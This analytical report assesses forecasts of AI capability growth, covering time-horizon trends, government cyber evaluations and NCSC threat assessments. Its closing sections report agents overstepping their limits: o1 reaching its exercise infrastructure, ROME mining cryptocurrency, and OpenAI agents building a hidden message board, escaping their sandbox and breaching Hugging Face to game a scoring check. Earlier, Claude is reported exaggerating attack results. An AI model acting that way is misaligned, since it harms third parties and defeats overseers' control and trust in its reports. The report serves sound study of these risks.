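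The logistic curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was at the bottom of the easy range, which would have helped its successors make large gains. This cannot explain the rise from one hour to twelve, because the easy range ends at 30 minutes.

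The estimated growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people differ. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It remains untested whether METR's most skilled contractors attempted the hardest tasks. If they did, the longest human times would be too short, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

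The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. Once an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the curve of success rate against task length falls to 50% beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends mostly on the shape the analysts assumed. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that length, the test can't distinguish a model on trend from one far ahead of it.

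### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI applies the same approach to security, measuring horizons at an 80% success rate. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, it limits the agent to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

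In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate, for the period since late 2024, was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate means 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold. The February figure did not depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

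Extending the faster trend from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes gives roughly 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit.

This is better evidence of a surprise than METR's twelve hours, because the two models beat a trend that AISI had already revised to be steeper. However, AISI had made the February estimate internally, so outsiders could not have planned around it, and AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* goes further, reporting progress "faster than anyone expected", but AISI compared the models with two fitted curves, which don't show what anyone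 expected. AISI also could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its test had only six long tasks, few human timings for them and a maximum length of 12 hours, so it had reached much the same limit as METR's.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether an agent can sustain a long attack, since performance on the separate tasks in its main test reveals little about this. In The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

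| Model | The Last Ones, complete attacks | Cooling Tower, complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

The table counts only attacks that the agent finished. AISI also records the average number of steps completed, which includes progress on unfinished attacks. That average can rise gradually over several models while the number of finished attacks jumps suddenly from zero to several.

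AISI cites the two versions of Mythos Preview as evidence that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model. The results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for this, because if luck had decided which nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the later version would have had six or more of the successes about 18% of the time. The three completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence, because no model had completed it before.

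Both networks were small, and nobody was watching for intruders or trying to shut them out. The agent also began inside the network, so the ranges did not test whether it could break in. However, AISI stopped the attempts at 100 million tokens and thinks agents would probably have got further with more. The results show that the best agents can carry out a long attack on an unguarded system, but not how they would do against a company with a security team. AISI is adding active defences to its next ranges.

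### Using a screen, mouse and keyboard

Most of METR's and AISI's tasks involve writing code or typing commands. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary programs, for example by editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. At its release in 2024, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed about 12%. The best score was 24.5% by the end of 2024 and 72.6% a year later.

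The score at the end of 2025 was far above the roughly 43% predicted by a straight line through the first two scores, and also above the median of 60% in the AI Digest survey. But two points are too few to establish a trend, and OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in between. Because of those changes, the final score also doesn't show that agents had caught up with the people tested in 2024. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Evidence that agents are ahead of trend in one field is therefore weak evidence about another.

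### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case of Mythos Preview

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one scale, so it can keep rising after scores on individual tests reach their ceilings. The best public models' ECI scores rose at a nearly constant rate from 2024 to September 2026. Epoch AI puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

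A constant rate of ECI growth is still very fast, because it can correspond to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. AISI's own analysis of METR's data gives 4.2 months, but this close match is not an independent check because the rule comes from the models that METR had measured.

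The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of many claims about AI progress, argued that Mythos Preview was close to trend. The software figures mostly support him. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes in November 2025. The horizon would reach about 1 hour 40 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.2 months. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which is a little under four months ahead of that trend. The lead could be noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 105 minutes. Including Mythos Preview in the series shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4, although a single model could not change it much.

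Marcus's argument does not extend to security, where Mythos Preview was far above both of AISI's trends. Anyone who judged the model by a general index would have missed that it stood out most in security.

### Measurements from the autumn of 2026

All the trends above depend mainly on models that companies had released or were about to release. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, including its work on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had accelerated. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own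 development?*

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the case for acceleration depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Naam's explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, which would speed up its own progress but not the frontier's. Both could be true, but outsiders can't work out how much each contributed because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR that this material could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

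The finding surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, because employees of AI companies had been saying much the same in public.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks, which should raise the limit of what it can measure, and more open-ended ones. Exponential growth continued on tasks whose results a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Agents did much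 worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Using OpenAI's data, Naam found that the length of task agents could handle at 80% success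 grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

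## Official cyber assessments and the record of vulnerabilities and attacks

AISI's tests measure what agents can do under set conditions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, judges how attackers will use those abilities. Since January 2024 it has published dated judgements about AI in official probability terms, so we can compare them with events.

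### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that "more advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025", which on the official scale means about a 25% to 35% chance of their being realised within eleven months. Its main example of an advanced use was a highly capable state using AI to generate advanced malware (malicious software). It also thought it "highly likely" (80% to 90%) that only groups with good training data, expertise and money would manage the more sophisticated uses.

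The best-documented cases of AI doing much of the work in an advanced attack date from 2025 or later, so the NCSC's judgement appears to have been right. This is only weak evidence of its skill, because a state that used AI to write malware in 2024 would have kept quiet about it, and unlikely events usually don't happen anyway. The NCSC had also assumed no significant breakthrough towards transformative AI, and warned that one could change the outlook for malware and zero-day exploits.

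The assessment's rating for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network, looks too low. The NCSC rated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack over the two years. For lateral movement, it expected "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, reports in *The AI Security Landscape* that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents for lateral movement, among other stages. At least one such operation, the espionage campaign described below, took place within the two years. The NCSC didn't define "minimal", so nobody can score the rating exactly.

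The next assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared on 7 May 2025. NCSC judged that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027." The next sentence, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop," has no probability word. "Unlikely" leaves a chance of roughly three in ten that such attacks will appear, but the second sentence, read literally, rules them out. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

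Events have already supported several judgements in the same document. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make intrusions more frequent and intense. In November 2026 it reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal's report *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers had combined agent software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They knocked some services offline and breached some systems. They used no new vulnerabilities, but they could work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. This fits the NCSC's expectation in 2025 that AI would mostly improve existing techniques and that more groups would get hold of them.

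The NCSC also considered it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days, and at least one case has been reported. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. So the agency got the general direction right. In May 2025 it also considered it highly likely that the most significant change would come in AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. Its warning that "technical surprise is likely" was sensible, but too general to be a real test of its foresight.

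### What the NCSC said in March 2026

In March 2026 the NCSC published *Why Cyber Defenders Need to Be Ready for Frontier AI*, a post by Paul J and Alan Steer. AISI also worked on the post and announced it in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an anonymous set of notes on the post, its main claim about the models' limits was that no public model had yet completed AISI's 32-step attack from start to finish.

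The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8 steps on average, or 15.6 with extended processing time. Its best single run reached 22 steps. The notes describe the progress over eighteen months as sixfold, from fewer than 2 steps to 15.6, but only the later figure includes extra time. Using 9.8 instead is fairer and gives a roughly fivefold gain. A full attempt cost about £65.

According to the notes, the models lost track during long operations and struggled when several processes ran at once. They were weak in specialist areas such as cryptography and malware development. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the attacks set off noticeable alerts. The NCSC added that these weaknesses were not permanent. It also thought money was replacing expertise as the main limit on attackers. In January 2024 it had expected exploit development and lateral movement to keep relying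 on human expertise in the near term.

The main claim was out of date within weeks, because AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes the important condition that AISI had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access.

Counting this as a failed forecast would be unfair, because the NCSC was describing models that were already public, gave no date by which a model would finish, and told defenders to expect rapid progress. But Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally before the post appeared, so a defender who took the post as a guide to the most capable model in existence was misled from the first day, though not because of any error in the tests. The same delay between developers having a model and outsiders being able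 to measure it distorted the baselines in the forecasting surveys.

The NCSC's later warnings are stronger. In June 2026 the agency judged that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, as reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Automated attacks on known flaws began to rise about three months later, although the scale of the increase is still unclear. In November the agency published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028.

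News summaries of the review give different probabilities for the same event. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* says AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in ransomware attacks on British infrastructure by 2028, while the trade association techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says this is likely. On the official scale, "likely" means only about 55% to 75%, so anyone who wants to score this judgement in 2028 will need the review's original wording.

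On 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had planted no flaw in it, so the models had to find a way in that its builders hadn't prepared. The common objection that range designers build in a route for models to find therefore doesn't apply here. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

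### Vulnerabilities found by AI, 2024 to 2026

Flaws in software that people use are better evidence than cyber-range results in one respect, because maintainers can confirm them. The table lists four landmarks.

| Work | Published | Flaws reported | Who confirmed them | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | November 2024 | 1, in the SQLite database | SQLite's developers | None |
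| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge final | August 2025 | 54 planted and 18 real | The organisers, for the planted flaws | About $152 per task |
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.6 | February and March 2026 | More than 500 in open-source software, 22 in Firefox | Anthropic's staff and outside researchers; Mozilla for Firefox | About $4,000 for attempts to build exploits |
| Anthropic, with Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Thousands | Contractors, for a sample | Under $20,000 for about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD |

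In a joint project called Big Sleep, Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, gave a language model recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for flaws similar to ones already fixed. The model found one that an attacker could have exploited, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google called this the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software, but cautioned that a conventional tool built for the same target would probably have done at least as well.

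DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, and also found 18 real flaws as a by-product. The systems were purpose-built and combined language models with older methods of analysing software, so the result is weaker evidence of what a general model could do by itself.

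Anthropic's work with Opus 4.6, which relied much more on the model, found 22 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high severity. But finding flaws was much easier than exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits, and those worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed.

Mythos Preview did far better on the same kind of test, with 181 working exploits. This result is more informative than the rise from one flaw to thousands, which depends heavily on how much code people searched and how much they spent. In two months, Anthropic's best model went from almost never turning these flaws into exploits to doing so routinely. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC New Zealand, pointed to the same difference on 23 April in *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, noting that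 other models could also find flaws but had not automated building exploits.

Independent confirmation came more slowly than Anthropic's claims. When the company announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so Anthropic could not safely describe most of them. Later in April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the model had found. In May, Anthropic reported on a larger batch of flaws in open-source software. Reviewers had checked about 1,750 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Roughly nine in ten were real, but only a little over six in ten deserved the rating. Maintainers had fixed fewer than a hundred of them.

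Government teams have also used these models on their own systems. techUK reports that Project DROMOS, an NCSC pilot, found hundreds of potential issues in government code. The number of real flaws among them could be much smaller. An NCSC official told Expert Insights that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

### Not trained for, but expected?

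Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these security skills and regards them as a side effect of general progress. AISI came to a similar view after testing GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%. The two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other, which makes a general cause more plausible than a special training method at one of them. This isn't proof, because outsiders can't inspect either company's training data, and ordinary programming data contains a good deal about security.

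When a company says "we did not train it for this", it is describing its methods, not whether anyone expected the skill, though people often take it to mean "nobody saw this coming". A skill that comes from better coding and autonomy is easier to predict than one that depends on secret training, since anyone can follow progress in coding. In April 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* predicted good hacking skills for this reason, and the NCSC singled out exploit development a month later.

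When Anthropic published the Firefox results in March 2026, it wrote that models probably wouldn't remain much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The prediction came true within five weeks. But Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview for some days when it published the results, so the prediction may have been based more on what staff had seen than on foresight.

Because Mythos Preview stood out most in security, someone who had correctly forecast its coding ability would still have underestimated how well it could attack. One possible reason is that an exploit requires many steps to succeed, so moderate gains at each step compound. If an exploit takes ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 70% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from about 3% to 35%. A general improvement could therefore produce a jump like the one in Firefox exploits without any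 special training, though whether that is what happened is unknown.

### The critics' case

Many security researchers doubted that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic suggested. The count of "thousands of vulnerabilities" was the company's own, and official bodies sometimes repeated it without adding evidence, as NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* does. Anthropic supported the model's severity ratings with a sample of 198 reports, in which contractors gave exactly the same rating 89% of the time. The results were worse for a larger batch in May. The two figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that readers should discount the model's severity ratings by perhaps a third, while accepting that most of the flaws are real.

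The security company AISLE raised another objection after showing small, cheap models the relevant parts of code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Many of the models recognised the problem. All eight that it tried spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a major achievement. AISLE concluded that the system around a model, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than having the best model.

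Somebody had already done the hardest part of the search for AISLE's models, which received only the few lines of code that mattered out of the millions in an operating system. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them with serious flaws. A model that recognises all ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 210 reports, fewer than one in twenty of them real. The same model would look perfect if testers showed it only the ten faulty functions. A fair comparison therefore has to include plenty of sound code, and it should require a working exploit as well as a diagnosis.

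AISLE's objection is a good argument against the idea that attackers would need Mythos Preview. A patient team could divide a program into small pieces, run a cheap model on all of them and use other software to discard the false alarms. The ability to find flaws would then be more widespread than the headlines implied, and would have emerged less suddenly. On this view, people underestimated what existing models could do with a good scaffold, which is as much a failure to elicit those models' abilities as a surprise about a new model.

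False positives still take people a lot of work to check. In a British government trial of frontier models, described in *When AI leaves the lab*, one team used several stages in which each agent challenged the previous one's findings. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line, rechecked whether the system was exposed and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the model their results as leads. The models do useful work in these arrangements, but they are far from securing software on their own.

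A maintainer has to read every false report, but an attacker can try each exploit and keep the one that works. A false positive rate that makes a model tiresome for defenders may therefore hardly matter to an attacker, as long as failed attempts take little time or money and don't alert the target.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The company had detected the activity in mid-September. A few of the attacks succeeded.

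The operators built a scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent and split the work into small tasks, which they presented as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing exploits, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to decide when to move from exploring a system to exploiting it.

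The share of the work an agent does is a poor measure of its autonomy. If an agent takes a thousand actions and a person makes five decisions, the agent accounts for 99.5% of the actions and decisions, but the attack may still be impossible without the person. Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The case therefore supports the NCSC's statement of May 2025 that skilled people would stay in the loop, though it also shows that they needed to do little of the routine work.

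Some security researchers questioned the account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same intruders, so outsiders could not confirm the attacks or who was behind them. It also did not explain how it had calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It first said the attack involved thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The attackers had mostly used ordinary, freely available tools, so some critics asked what the AI had added beyond speed, and Anthropic in effect replied that speed and scale were what mattered.

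Later reports make the general picture more credible, though they don't verify this case. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about two-thirds had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so it would miss skilled attackers who avoided detection or ran open models on their own machines.

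### OpenAI's cyber risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two upper levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

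OpenAI was not taken by surprise when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In November 2025 it said it expected its models to reach that level in the near future. In December it reported that its models' score on a set of security competition problems had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and said it was preparing as though every new model might be High. It applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 as a precaution, because it had no definite proof that the model had reached High but could not rule it out.

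OpenAI's models reached the Critical level less than seven months after they reached High. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it said Astra was its first model at that level. The August warning does not count as a forecast, because it came only 25 days before the decision and concerned a model OpenAI had already built. OpenAI's earlier statements about High gave no date for Critical, so we can't say whether seven months was faster than the company expected.

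The levels are also limited as evidence because OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached one. It has reasons to be cautious, as it was in February, and commercial reasons to delay, since a higher level brings restrictions on who can use the model. Both would make the date of a designation a less reliable guide to when the ability appeared. After the September decision, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so most attackers could not obtain them from the company.

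### Has the 2025 judgement failed?

The NCSC's critics could argue that its May 2025 judgement failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to. The judgement was about the "development" of fully automated attacks and made no exception for accidents, so on a plain reading it includes an attack that comes out of a laboratory by mistake. OpenAI's decision on Astra adds to the case, because OpenAI's definition of Critical comes close to what the NCSC had called unlikely. The Zero Energy result also supports the critics' case.

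In the NCSC's defence, its assessment is about the threat from hostile states and criminals, and the sentence about keeping people in the loop refers to "skilled cyber actors". OpenAI's agents were not working for any such group, and the public could not use the main model involved. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the summer's incidents a serious reminder of the risks, as quoted in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026), but he was talking about how developers should build and supervise their models, not what hostile hackers can do.

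Public evidence about hostile attackers mostly favours the defence. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and deceiving people, according to techUK. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. The automated attacks since September 2026 may need little supervision, but they exploit old flaws with common tools, so calling them advanced would be an exaggeration. NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* likewise describes criminals who automate large parts of an attack while people remain involved.

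These figures are limited because the familiar routes show only how an intruder got in, not whether a person or an AI agent did the work. An agent can send a phishing message or try a stolen password as well as a person can. Investigators may also be unable to tell from the traces whether a human approved each stage. One of the 80 serious cases could therefore have been a fully automated attack by a capable state that nobody recognised as such.

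On the public evidence, the NCSC's judgement still holds in early December 2026 as a forecast about hostile actors, but it is wrong about what AI systems can do. The NCSC expected attackers to need skilled people, whereas part of what now holds them back is that developers restrict their strongest models. That protection would weaken quickly if someone stole such a model or openly released an equally capable one.

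Even a clear failure of the forecast would be only weak evidence about the NCSC's judgement. If we take "unlikely" as 30%, someone who had put the chance of such an attack at 80% would have given it only about 2.7 times the probability that the NCSC did. The rating of lateral movement and the speed with which the March 2026 statement went out of date also suggest that the agency underestimated how soon agents would manage the later stages of an attack. But its judgements about wider access, more attacks and better zero-day discovery were all sound.

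## Developers' own reports of agents going beyond what was planned

The break-in at Hugging Face is a poor match for a forecast about hostile hackers, because nobody ordered it. It is the largest in a series of incidents since 2024 that developers have reported themselves. Few of these developers had written down what they expected their agents to do, so readers mostly have to infer those expectations from how the developers designed their tests and what they told the agents.

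### Two early cases, o1 and ROME

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, describes a security exercise that went wrong. The model had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target failed to start, and a misconfiguration let the model reach the software that ran the exercise. The model used that software to get the text without attacking the target. OpenAI had believed that the target was running and that the model could reach nothing else on the network.

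The steps were ordinary system administration, and OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low in the same document. The model behaved unexpectedly after a set-up error, but showed no sign of a new skill. OpenAI noted at the time that the model had kept pursuing its goal after the intended route had closed, and had gathered extra resources to do so. Many of the later cases also start with a task that the agent cannot finish as intended.

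Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to write code and operate a computer. In their technical report from the end of 2025, they wrote that they had expected it to work on its assigned tasks inside a sandbox. One morning, the company's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but when they checked the times of the alerts against their training records, the traffic matched periods when ROME was running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining, although neither was requested or needed for any task.

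Mining software is easy to run, so the surprise was in the agent's behaviour rather than its capability. The team's controls were also weaker than it had thought. The evidence is weaker than for o1, because it consists of the team's own logs and nothing links the mining to a goal the agent had. The team called the mining a side effect of training by reward, which doesn't explain why the agent turned to mining in particular.

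### What OpenAI assumed before July 2026

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company's engineers thought each agent would be alone in its own sandbox and could install software through an internal package service without connecting directly to the internet. OpenAI's filters against misuse were switched off, so containing the agents depended mostly on these barriers.

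The belief that each agent was working alone was the first to prove wrong. In May, during training, an agent that could not get a file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note, and the service gradually became a message board. The agents needed no exploit for this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, some had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.

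On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym tests gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, saw that agents were using the service to pass messages, and advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. While restoring it, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights, blocked the flaws they knew about and withdrew the shared login. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

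Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and soon set up a new message board. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details left exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers that handle datasets on the live platform and copied four private code repositories. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), OpenAI said in July that agents had also entered accounts on four other services, though none of those intrusions was as severe.

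OpenAI did not know about this while it was happening. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, the day after a separate alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) judges the company's monitoring inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the tests.

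### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. About 700 of those that did joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

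The agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they concluded from it that the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Much of the activity on the board was a search for ways to get such answers past the program. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have submitted the answers they already had.

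OpenAI gives a simpler account of the motive, in which the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account, the agents wanted a score they hadn't earned, a long-familiar problem in AI training. The investigators found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, because it would help the other agents on the board. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post of the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

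The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in the time available, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They warn that the analysis agents made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of whatever transcript they were reading, and may have made the attackers look better coordinated than they were.

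The total number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from stored files. The account of motive depends much more on the agents that did the analysis, although the investigators checked samples themselves. OpenAI's own account is the only source for the events of May and early June, because the investigators were not asked to examine them and did not see the company's report before it was published.

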